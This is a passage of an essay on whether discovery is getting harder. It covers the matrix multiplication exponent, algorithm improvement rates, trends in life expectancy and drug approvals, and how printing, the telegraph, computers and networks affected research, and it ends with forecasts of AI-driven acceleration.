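| 1969 | 3 | 2.8074 | 14-fold |
| 1969–1990 | 2.8074 | 2.3755 | 390-fold |
| 1990–September 2026 | 2.3755 | 2.3712 | 6 percent |
| October 2026 | 2.3712 | 2.25 | 5-fold |

The October step lowered the exponent about 28 times as much as the previous 36 years of work. Counting records would give a very different picture, because Zadeh lists eight between 1969 and 1990, which together lowered the exponent by 0.62, and ten from 2010 onwards, which lowered it by about 0.004.

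The late records also required elaborate searches. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, lowered the exponent by 0.00016 with the help of an AI system. Zadeh then optimised 212,820 numbers to lower it by another 0.00002, in a paper dated four days after OpenAI's much larger improvement.

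*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains the long plateau by separating new frameworks from better calculations within an existing one. Strassen introduced one framework, the laser method, in 1986. It extracts many matrix products from a calculation that takes few operations. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd improved the method in 1990, and every later improvement before October 2026 refined it for the same family of calculations. By 2015 researchers had proved that a broad version of the approach could never bring the exponent below 2.3078.

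The laser method discards many products because they share variables in incompatible ways. According to Li, the main advance in OpenAI's preprints is a way to combine such products into a larger one. Applied to the calculation Strassen studied in 1986, this lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322, already lower than any bound the later refinements achieved. Progress had therefore stalled for lack of an idea that more work on the old calculations had not supplied.

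Several mathematicians have since written their own proofs of the 9/4 bound. Two of these proofs, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026), also extend the bound to every number system in which division works.

It is less certain that 9/4 is the final answer. Mathematicians had generally conjectured that the exponent was 2, but in November OpenAI claimed a proof that it can't be below 9/4. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that a computer has checked a narrower version that leaves out division, but it found no announcement of an independent expert review. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) uses the lower bound only as an assumption. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental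 Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. If OpenAI is right, mathematicians will have solved the problem and the exponent will never fall again.

The improvements in the table do not make practical computers correspondingly faster, because methods with low exponents can have such large overheads that they are faster only for impossibly large matrices. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's mathematical papers, notes that the original 9/4 proof gives no matrix size at which the method would beat existing ones.

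### How fast algorithms improve

Matrix multiplication is a single, unusually famous problem. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to study 113 "families" of algorithms, each of which solves a single problem exactly. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with input size.

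About half the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because a new method made a previously hopeless calculation feasible. Larger inputs gain more from better algorithms:

| Size of input | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
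| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

These are averages over long periods, so they can make sudden progress look smooth. If one discovery makes an algorithm a million times faster and is the only improvement in 40 years, the average improvement is 41 percent a year. Sherry and Thompson describe improvements as large but infrequent. For example, optimal binary search trees help computers find stored items quickly. In 1971, the growth in the number of steps needed by the best exact method for building them went from exponential to nearly linear, and by their measure it has not improved since.

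Progress looks steadier when it comes from many small gains. Programmers can often speed up software by tuning it or finding better shortcuts, without changing how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Better hardware may also help. The blog Overcoming Bias suggests that researchers often have plenty of ideas for algorithms but need more computing power to explore them, which would explain why some algorithms improve about as fast as hardware. In matrix multiplication, larger searches within one framework brought small, frequent gains, and a new idea that replaced the framework brought a large jump.

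Sherry and Thompson found that discovery across all algorithm families peaked in the 1970s, when researchers created 23 new families and improved 34 percent of those already known. Both rates fell in later decades. Researchers may have used up the easy ideas, but some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limits, and some researchers may have moved from exact methods to approximate ones, which the survey leaves out. The decline is therefore evidence of slower progress on classical problems, but not necessarily in computing as a whole.

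### What the counts miss

Lists of solved problems leave out much of what mathematicians value, such as new definitions, theories and connections between fields. Hilbert's tenth problem was to find a procedure that could test any equation of a certain kind. Proving that no such procedure exists required a definition of a procedure, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others developed in the 1930s. That definition also became a foundation of computer science, but a count of Hilbert's solved problems includes only the final proof in 1970.

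Similarly, a survival study would count Andrew Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as the end of a 357-year wait. Many mathematicians consider it a greater achievement that he proved a link between elliptic curves and modular forms, two apparently distant subjects. The theorem itself has few direct uses, but Wiles's methods led to further results.

A problem can also be valuable for the methods people invent while failing to solve it. Many of Paul Erdős's problems have led mathematicians to develop deep methods over decades, according to Thomas Bloom, who studies them and is cited in The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. The new technique for matrix multiplication also has other uses. Li uses it to prove that two exponents are equal, where mathematicians had previously known only a rough relation between them.

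OpenAI's November paper also claims a new limit on how efficiently circuits can check a list for duplicates, which a graph of the matrix exponent would not include. Tel Aviv University computer scientist Or Zamir thinks this by-product could be more important than the headline matrix result, as Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports.

Expert judgement could capture some of these contributions, but mathematicians know some fields better than others. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture before its disproof, but he writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that he feels the importance of problems nearer his own work "in my bones". A survey like Collison and Nielsen's would therefore need judges who could compare discoveries across fields that few people know equally well.

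## Medicine: life expectancy and new drugs

Medical progress can be measured in years of life, while physics and mathematics have no comparable unit. Medicine also provides the best-known linear trend in the debate. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracked life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year. Since about 1840, this record, which women held throughout, had risen by three months a year.

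Life expectancy has repeatedly passed the limits experts predicted for it, on average within five years of the prediction, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. A 1928 study put the limit below 65, but life expectancy in New Zealand had already passed that limit. This record is a good reason to distrust claims that the limit is near, but it doesn't show that life expectancy will keep rising at the same pace.

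### What a gain of one year requires

Demographers usually report period life expectancy. They take the death rates at every age in one calendar year and calculate how long a newborn would live, on average, if those rates never changed. But rates do change, so a girl born in 1950 faced the 1950 death rate for infants and the 2020 death rate for 70-year-olds. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of the people born in a given year, but nobody knows it for certain until almost all of them have died.

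Raising the life expectancy of 1,000 newborns by one year takes 1,000 extra years of life in total. Doctors could add those years by saving about 15 babies who go on to live to 65, or 100 people aged 75 who each live another ten years. Early gains came largely from saving children from infections, and later ones from preventing and treating heart disease and cancer in older people. The gains from saving children shrink as fewer of them die. Where three babies in every thousand die, saving all of them would add only about a quarter of a year to life expectancy.

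Linear gains in life expectancy can also require an exponential fall in death rates. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age would give people the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years of life. Halving it again would add about eight more. On this rough model, a gain of 2.5 years a decade requires death rates to fall by about 2 percent every year.

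### Signs that the line has bent

Some demographers doubt that record life expectancy ever followed a single straight line. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the record rose more slowly while medicine was reducing heart disease than while it was defeating infections. Bloom and colleagues report that American life expectancy rose by 3.8 years a decade in the first half of the twentieth century but by 1.8 years a decade after 1950. *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950* (Cardona and Bishai, 2018) finds that, among countries with a life expectancy of at least 71, the gain per decade halved from 4.8 years in the 1950s to 2.4 in the 2000s. But 2.4 years is almost exactly the record's long-run pace, so the slowdown may reflect countries finishing their catch-up with the record.

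The newer evidence is harder to explain that way. In 2024 the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and his co-authors studied the world's longest-lived populations and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of 6.5 years since 1990, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is about 2.2 years a decade over the 29 years to 2019, not far below the old pace. But the gains shrank during the period, and in several countries they fell below 0.2 years annually, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024). South Korea and Hong Kong were exceptions. Even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's team expects only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have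 Reached its Upper Limit*.

Olshansky concludes that ageing itself now limits what medicine can achieve, and he calls this limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, largely agrees about the past. But he points out that nobody put a treatment for ageing into use in those years, so the data can't show whether one would work (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now*, 2024). The demographers Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis replied that researchers shouldn't ignore more optimistic scenarios (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues*, 2024). In 2021, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher still described the old trend as continuing.

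Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe to find those leading in life expectancy within countries. The table gives the average gain in life expectancy in days per year. The old record pace would be about 91 days per year.

| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
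|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Bonnet and colleagues call the gains in life expectancy in leading regions remarkably stable and infer that longer lives are possible. That description fits men in the single best region, but women in the top tenth of regions gained about a quarter less per year in the 2010s than in the 1990s. Their gains in the 2010s were also less than half the old record pace.

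Period figures can also mislead, since an epidemic lowers them for a year without changing how long most people live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore studies birth cohorts in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37 to 52 percent less. On the old trend, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but no cohort in the forecasts reaches that average.

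Forecasts of this kind have been too low before. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, one method underestimated life expectancy by an average of 2.4 years, which is 79 percent of the gap it now predicts between the old trend and future life expectancy. For the most accurate method, the error was 13 percent of the predicted gap. Deaths that have already happened are better evidence. In Switzerland, smaller gains among children under five account for 54 percent of the slowdown, and smaller gains among everyone under 20 account for 70 percent. Even if mortality at every age improved twice as fast as forecast, life expectancy would still rise more slowly than it used to. Much of the slowdown therefore reflects medicine's success in saving children, and it would have occurred even if research on diseases of old age had gone well.

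### Years of life per trial

To compare health gains with research, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by progress against a single disease. They multiplied the disease's share of deaths by the years a typical victim loses and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths and its typical victim loses 12 years, a 10 percent fall adds 0.3 years to life expectancy. After its death rate has halved, the disease causes only about a seventh of deaths, and another 10 percent fall adds 0.17 years. The gains therefore shrink even if doctors keep reducing the death rate by the same percentage.

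For research effort, they counted articles on each disease in PubMed, a medical database, and separately those reporting clinical trials.

| Disease | Rise in articles | Fall in years saved per article | Rise in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
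| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Heart disease research comes closest to linear progress sustained by growing effort. The years of life saved went up and down without a large trend, so research productivity fell about as much as effort rose. For cancer as a whole, the result depends on how effort is measured. Productivity per article hardly changed in three decades.

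Research productivity in the cancer figures also rose for a time, with each trial saving more years of life than the last until the mid-1980s. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one, and for breast cancer from about 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder, which a fixed β can't capture.

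Part of that rise and fall could come from their measure of cancer deaths, which is the share of patients who die within five years of diagnosis. Suppose a woman dies of cancer at 70. If doctors found the tumour when she was 67, she counts as a death within five years, but if screening found it at 64, she counts as a survivor. Screening can save lives, but wider screening can also improve this statistic without anyone living longer.

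### Eroom's law

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors calculated how many new drugs American regulators had approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called this trend Eroom's law, spelling the "Moore" in Moore's law backwards.

Approvals per dollar of research spending fell because spending rose while the number of approvals per year showed little trend. Cotton-Barratt gives the roughly linear growth in the total number of approved drugs as an example of logarithmic returns. Bloom and colleagues found a slower decline, with research productivity halving every 20 years from 1970. They divided spending by researchers' wages and included some years after 2010, when approvals recovered.

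Scannell and his co-authors proposed four main causes, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to improve on every earlier drug for the same condition, and the earlier ones become cheap when their patents expire. Fewer good ideas would then be worth selling, even if they were as common as ever.

Competition from existing drugs also makes trials larger. If an untreated disease kills 20 percent of patients and a drug halves that rate, a trial needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual significance threshold. If a later drug reduces deaths from 10 to 8 percent, its trial needs about 3,200 in each group, or 16 times as many.

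Another cause is cautious regulation. After a drug harms people, regulators demand more evidence, and they seldom relax the rules. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960, and in 1962 the United States began requiring proof that drugs work. Such rules raise the cost of each approval, but they also keep out useless drugs, so a fall in approvals per dollar overstates any fall in benefits to patients.

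Scannell and his co-authors also argued that companies that had earned high returns added staff and projects in the hope of beating rivals, whether or not the extra people helped. If so, part of the decline reflects spending that produced no additional drugs.

Their last explanation is that companies came to rely on testing huge numbers of chemicals against a single protein that biologists had linked to a disease. Automation made this screening far faster and cheaper, yet drugs still became more expensive, probably because many chemicals that act on the protein don't help patients, and faster screening finds more of those too. This is the strongest evidence in medicine that exponential improvement in a research tool need not speed up the research.

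The four explanations are hard to separate because all of them predict rising costs. The OECD's report on AI in science notes that Scannell also found that the financial return on health research had fallen. That would fit the competition explanation, but wasteful spending would also lower returns.

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 but was down only 5-fold by 2014. The drug centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 21 new drugs in 2010, a record 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. On average, it approved about twice as many a year from 2017 to 2024 as in the 2000s. Drugs are still expensive to develop, though. The consultancy Deloitte estimated that large companies spent an average of about $2.2 billion per drug in 2024, including the cost of failures.

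The count also gives every drug equal weight. About half of those approved in 2023 and 2024 were for rare diseases, which often have no established treatment to outperform and allow smaller trials. Companies can therefore raise the number of approvals by choosing different diseases, without getting better at treating common ones.

### Science, sanitation, income and behaviour

Research explains only part of the rise in life expectancy. Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues (2025), in *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, attribute the long rise to better nutrition, better living standards and the control of diseases such as cholera and tuberculosis. In England, deaths from tuberculosis fell for decades before the first effective drug arrived in the 1940s. Clean water did depend on the discovery that germs in sewage cause disease, but the gains came when cities built pipes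 and filters, often long afterwards.

Income can't explain all of the rise in life expectancy either. *Global divergence in critical income for adult and childhood survival* fits a curve on which life expectancy rises with national income but flattens towards a maximum. Between 1970 and 2007, the estimated maximum rose from 67.8 to 75.5 years. The income a country needed to reach half the maximum fell by 18 percent, even though that level was almost four years higher. The curve can't separate the effects of new medicines from those of vaccination campaigns or schooling.

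Behaviour matters most for the recent slowdown. Across 20 European countries and UK nations, Steel and colleagues found that the average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 0.23 years in 1990–2011 to 0.15 in 2011–19, mainly because deaths from heart disease and strokes fell more slowly. England's gain dropped from 0.25 to 0.07, while Norway's rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23. Doctors in both countries read the same journals and can prescribe largely the same drugs, so a shortage of discoveries can't explain the difference. Steel and colleagues point to diet, weight and government policy, and suggest that better treatment of cholesterol and blood pressure did not offset their effects.

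Comparing diseases within one country is a better test of whether research saves lives than looking at the national trend, since income and general living conditions affect all the diseases. Lichtenberg, in *The impact of biomedical innovation on cancer mortality*, asks whether deaths fell most for the types of cancer that gained the most new medical ideas, after allowing for changes in the number of people diagnosed. Bloom and colleagues cite related work in which he found that mortality was later lower for types of cancer that had more research articles written about them. However, scientists may also write more about cancers that are becoming treatable.

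### Steps that take calendar time

Some medical research takes years however many people work on it, which matters for forecasts that AI will compress decades of medical progress into years. A trial of whether a drug reduces deaths within five years of treatment has to follow its last patient for five years. More staff can recruit patients and analyse results faster, but they can't shorten the follow-up.

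Larger trials can sometimes replace longer ones. Suppose researchers need to observe 400 deaths and 2 percent of patients die each year. With 10,000 patients they wait two years, and with 40,000 they wait six months. But if the drug slows damage that takes five years to become fatal, its benefit won't appear in six months however many patients take part. Rare or delayed side effects set a similar limit.

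The first Covid-19 vaccines show that money and urgency can greatly shorten development. Pfizer and BioNTech went from the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in the United States in eleven months. They overlapped stages that companies usually run in sequence and enrolled about 43,000 people in the main trial. Infections were also so common that the 170 cases in their final analysis accumulated within four months. A trial for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's cannot collect results that quickly.

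Ageing is the extreme case. Eating less lengthens the lives of worms, flies and mice, and researchers can observe a worm's whole life in weeks. Mair says a definitive test in people would have to follow hundreds of them over a lifetime, which he considers impossible. Scientists hope to get answers sooner by using measures of "biological age", such as chemical changes in the blood. But before they can trust such a measure, they need to show that treatments which improve it also lengthen people's lives, which also takes years.

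## Whether printing, the telegraph, computers and the internet sped up discovery

Like automated drug screening, earlier information technologies helped with particular steps. Printing made copying easier, the telegraph sending news, computers calculating, and the internet sending and searching for information. Whether they sped up discovery as a whole is some guide to what AI might do.

Science was growing anyway, so a rise in discoveries after a new technology arrives is weak evidence that the technology caused it. Economists have compared people or places that got a technology early with similar ones that did not. These comparisons can show that a technology helped its users, but they can't easily measure how much it raised the worldwide total of discoveries, because some of the gains may have come at other people's expense.

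### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first printing press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had opened presses in 205 cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds, according to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011). Economists had found no evidence that printing affected national productivity or incomes, so Dittmar compared cities instead.

He used population growth as a sign of prosperity and allowed for each city's size, location, institutions and other advantages. Cities that had presses by 1500 had grown no faster than similar cities in the century before, but they grew 60 percent faster in the century after. His baseline estimate implies that an early press made a city about 21 percent larger in 1600 than it would otherwise have been.

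Printers might have picked cities that were about to boom. Dittmar checked this using distance from Mainz. Few people knew the technique at first, so it spread outwards from there, and nearer cities tended to get presses sooner. Distance did not predict how fast cities had grown before printing. When he used only the differences in adoption explained by distance, the estimated effect on growth was still very large.

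This is evidence about commerce more than science. Most of the advantage went to ports. Inland cities gained only modestly, and the estimate for them was statistically insignificant. Dittmar attributes this to the hundreds of handbooks printers sold that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. He thinks printing probably did less for industrial techniques, which spread mainly when skilled workers moved.

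In a preliminary draft, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) studied printing's effect on science using the payrolls of seven Italian universities. He could not repeat the comparison between cities, because the scientific effects came mostly in places that would have adopted printing early regardless of their location. Before 1475 the average science professor earned 2.1 times as much as a skilled worker, and afterwards 3.9 times. For other professors the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.9. The share of courses on scientific subjects also began to rise.

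Universities evidently wanted more science and paid for it. In the idea production function, that is an increase in research effort, which doesn't show how fast knowledge grew. Dittmar also reports that invention and scientific activity increased, particularly in university cities. But without comparable cities that printing didn't affect, it is hard to separate printing's effect from the other changes of the Renaissance. In LSE Business Review, Dittmar and Skipper Seabold write that there is "very little evidence" on how printing influenced the production of knowledge.

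### Telegrams and letters

Before July 1866, news took 7 to 15 days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. The first lasting telegraph cable cut that to one day. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, measured the effect on the cotton trade. Merchants buying cotton in New York had to guess what it would fetch in Liverpool, so fresher news helped them ship more when demand was high. Average exports rose and the price gap between the two ports narrowed. Steinwender estimates the gain at 8 percent of the yearly value of American cotton exports.

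Scientists probably gained less from the telegraph than merchants did, because saving ten days matters a great deal when prices change daily but not much when an experiment takes a year. Telegrams also suited only some kinds of information, and much laboratory skill is hard to convey in one. *Spinning the Web*, a study of the cotton textile industry, found that the telegraph increased trade in intermediate goods more than in finished ones, because buyers could specify intermediate goods in words without inspecting a sample.

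The telegraph may have helped research more by creating a new field than by speeding up messages. *Did the Telegraph Lead Electrification?* draws on a sample of the 5,300 patents that 250 telegraph inventors obtained between 1836 and 1929. It concludes that their knowledge and networks were essential to later electrical inventions. This benefit is plausible, but the finding doesn't measure the pace of discovery.

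The nearest evidence on research comes from Britain's postal reform of 1840, when a flat rate of one penny replaced postage that rose with distance. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) tracks citations in the *Philosophical Transactions* from 1830 to 1849. Scientists cited distant colleagues less than nearby ones, and Hanlon and colleagues estimate that the reform removed about 70 percent of the part of this gap due to communication costs.

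They also found that, after allowing for transport links and population, towns produced more patents if the reform had made it much cheaper to write to the rest of the country. So cheaper letters seem to have led to new technology as well as more contact. But the study compares towns that gained a lot from the reform with towns that gained less, so it can't show how much patenting rose in Britain as a whole.

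### Computers and the slow start of electrification

In 2007 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. His estimates show enormous gains, as Kurzweil's series does, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. By comparison, the price of printed books fell by about 2.4 percent a year, halving about every 29 years.

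Productivity made no comparable jump. In 1987 Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity gains appeared in the mid-1990s, but they were small compared with the gains in computing.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation based on electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920.

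A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts and belts. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners had little reason to make this change while their old buildings and engines still worked.

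Productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David attributed roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors, and suggested that computers might take about as long as the motors had to raise productivity.

The productivity gains of the 1990s arrived about forty years after companies began buying computers, much as David's comparison suggests. But they faded within ten years, while in Gordon's account the electrical era kept productivity growing quickly until 1970. David's comparison is also hard to refute, because someone can always describe a missing effect as late.

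The argument that new technology takes decades to raise productivity fits research less well than factories. Physicists and meteorologists were using electronic computers by about 1950, before most companies had them. If computers greatly sped up science as a whole, the effect has had more than seventy years to appear. Yet Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity kept falling at much the same rate throughout.

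The effects of a new technology aren't always delayed, either. The cotton trade responded to the telegraph within a year because merchants only had to put a newer price into a calculation they already made. Factory owners, by contrast, needed decades to rearrange the work.

### Networks, and a war that cut them

BITNET, an early academic network that let researchers exchange email and files, linked three institutions in 1981, 66 by 1984 and 225 by 1990. Because universities joined in different years, *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) could compare collaboration between pairs of universities before and after both had connected. In papers from seven electrical engineering journals, collaboration rose by about 40 percent on average.

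Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones nearby, so email seems to have helped most where people could also meet. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide the work, with one university running an experiment on expensive equipment and another analysing the data.

More collaboration doesn't necessarily mean more discovery. The seven journals published a fairly stable number of papers, so the study could detect a shift towards joint work but not an increase in the total. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) come closer to measuring output. They found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, mostly in new teams and on subjects close to science. Patents unrelated to science and patents by corporate inventors without university connections did not increase, so a general boom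 in invention is an unlikely explanation.

The web later made searching easier, with mixed results. In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported that as journals put more of their back issues online, researchers cited fewer articles, and newer ones. Easier searching may therefore have contributed to the narrowing of attention that Park and colleagues blame for falling disruption.

The First World War provides the same kind of test in reverse, because it cut scientists off from journals and colleagues in enemy countries. Allied scientists kept boycotting those of the Central Powers into the 1920s. In 2018 the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on it from home. After 1914 the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less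 research that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including fewer that later appeared in patents.

This is the strongest evidence that access to other people's results affects discovery itself. It may still overstate what a new network can add, because scientists in 1914 had built their work around foreign journals, and losing them could hurt more than gaining an extra source would help. The boycott also ended visits and shared conferences, which a network doesn't fully replace.

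### Why the overall trend did not bend

| Change | What became cheaper or dearer | How fast | Main measured effect | Evidence on discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Copying became cheaper | 205 cities in 50 years | Faster city growth, mostly in ports | Higher pay for science professors |
| Penny Post | Letters became cheaper | Nationwide in 1840 | More citations between distant scientists | More patents in towns that gained most |
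| Transatlantic telegraph | News became faster | At once, in 1866 | Gain worth 8 percent of cotton exports | Almost none |
| Computers | Calculation became cheaper | Over decades | A ten-year rise in productivity growth | No visible rise in research productivity |
| BITNET | Messages and files became cheaper to send | 3 to 225 institutions in nine years | About 40 percent more collaboration | More science-based patents |
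| First World War | Foreign research became harder to get | From 1914 | Fewer citations to recent foreign work | Fewer top papers and new terms |

Most direct comparisons find benefits from new tools, but progress in the twentieth century shows no matching acceleration. One explanation is that the tools kept progress going while discovery got harder. American research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year even as researchers' computers improved. If better computers made each researcher 1 percent more effective every year, research productivity would have fallen by about 6 percent a year without them, and progress would have been slower. Information technology's large share of recent American productivity growth is consistent with this explanation.

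Another explanation is that the tools sped up only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of her time calculating and looking things up. If both became instant, she could do 25 percent more research. Spread over forty years, the gain is less than 0.6 percent a year, which would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

Both views can be true, since a tool that speeds up a fifth of the work also offsets some of the rising difficulty. They differ over how much science would have slowed without the tools, which we can't observe. A partial test would be to compare similar fields that use a lot of computing with fields that use little. Chip design relies heavily on computers and has an unusually low β, but chips have other advantages, so this case is weak evidence.

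The direct studies fit the partial speed-up explanation better, because the benefits they measured went to particular groups, such as merchants in ports, universities that could share a project, and inventors close to science. Whichever explanation is right, the historical trend already includes the arrival of several powerful tools, so another tool of the same kind would be a reason to expect the trend to continue rather than steepen.

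### Whether AI belongs in this series

With each of these technologies, people still chose the questions, thought of explanations and judged the answers. Better tools helped each researcher, but the number of capable people limited research. An AI system that does some of the reasoning could ease that limit, since copying it doesn't take the years needed to train a new researcher.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about the history of technology, not about technical details. It contrasts "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to change society profoundly, with "skeptics". The transformationalists' basic argument comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 combined the ideas of accelerating technology, machines that improve machines, and competition to build them first.

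The idea of acceleration is much older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling of coal extraction to propose a law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The failure of his forecast is a good reason to distrust extrapolated curves, but it doesn't refute the argument that reasoning machines could do research, because that argument doesn't depend on a curve.

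The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for treating AI like earlier technologies in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Faster progress in methods doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount. Like David, they cite electrification, and they expect AI's economic effects to take decades.

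In science, this means laboratories would have to learn which AI results to trust, change how they check those results and reorganize their work. Until then, AI would produce more hypotheses than anyone could test.

Critics reply that people have taken up AI much faster than factories took up motors, because it runs on computers they already own and follows instructions in ordinary language. Unlike a motor, a capable AI system could also do some of the reorganising, such as planning a laboratory's workflow, writing its software and training its staff. AI companies that use their own models for research don't have to wait for other organisations to change.

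The case that AI will speed up discovery more than earlier technologies did is strongest where most of the work is reasoning. OpenAI's new bound on matrix multiplication depended on a new idea, and mathematicians could check it without building anything. None of the earlier technologies supplied such an idea. The case is weaker where researchers have to wait for patients, instruments or permission. Even if an AI system had designed the ideal electric factory in 1890, most owners would still have waited for their steam engines to wear out before switching.

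## What each view implies for forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. By a century of progress they mean what the world would achieve by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the pace of the last hundred years.

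### From human effort to AI effort

The argument for AI-driven acceleration starts from growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable models each year as the year before.

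Growth in AI research effort hardly matters while AI does little of the research. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. A year later people contribute 104 and AI 25, for a total of 129. The year after that, the figures are 108 and 625, for a total of 733. Once AI contributes as much effort as people do, its growth rate largely determines how fast total research effort grows.

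In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches people, the computing power used to train models stops growing and AI research effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in total. (They write ten-billion-fold in one passage, but their table and the yearly rate both give ten million.) In their aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own improvement, and effort rises 25-fold a year. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires effort to grow at least 600-fold, so even the conservative scenario would yield more than three hundred years of progress.

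The forecast depends on counting cheaper and better models as extra researchers. A company that can run a million copies of a model has the equivalent of a million researchers only if the copies can do everything researchers do.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had made a similar forecast for biology and medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had begun to help improve itself across the industry and called on companies to coordinate the pace.

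### A century in a decade under logarithmic returns

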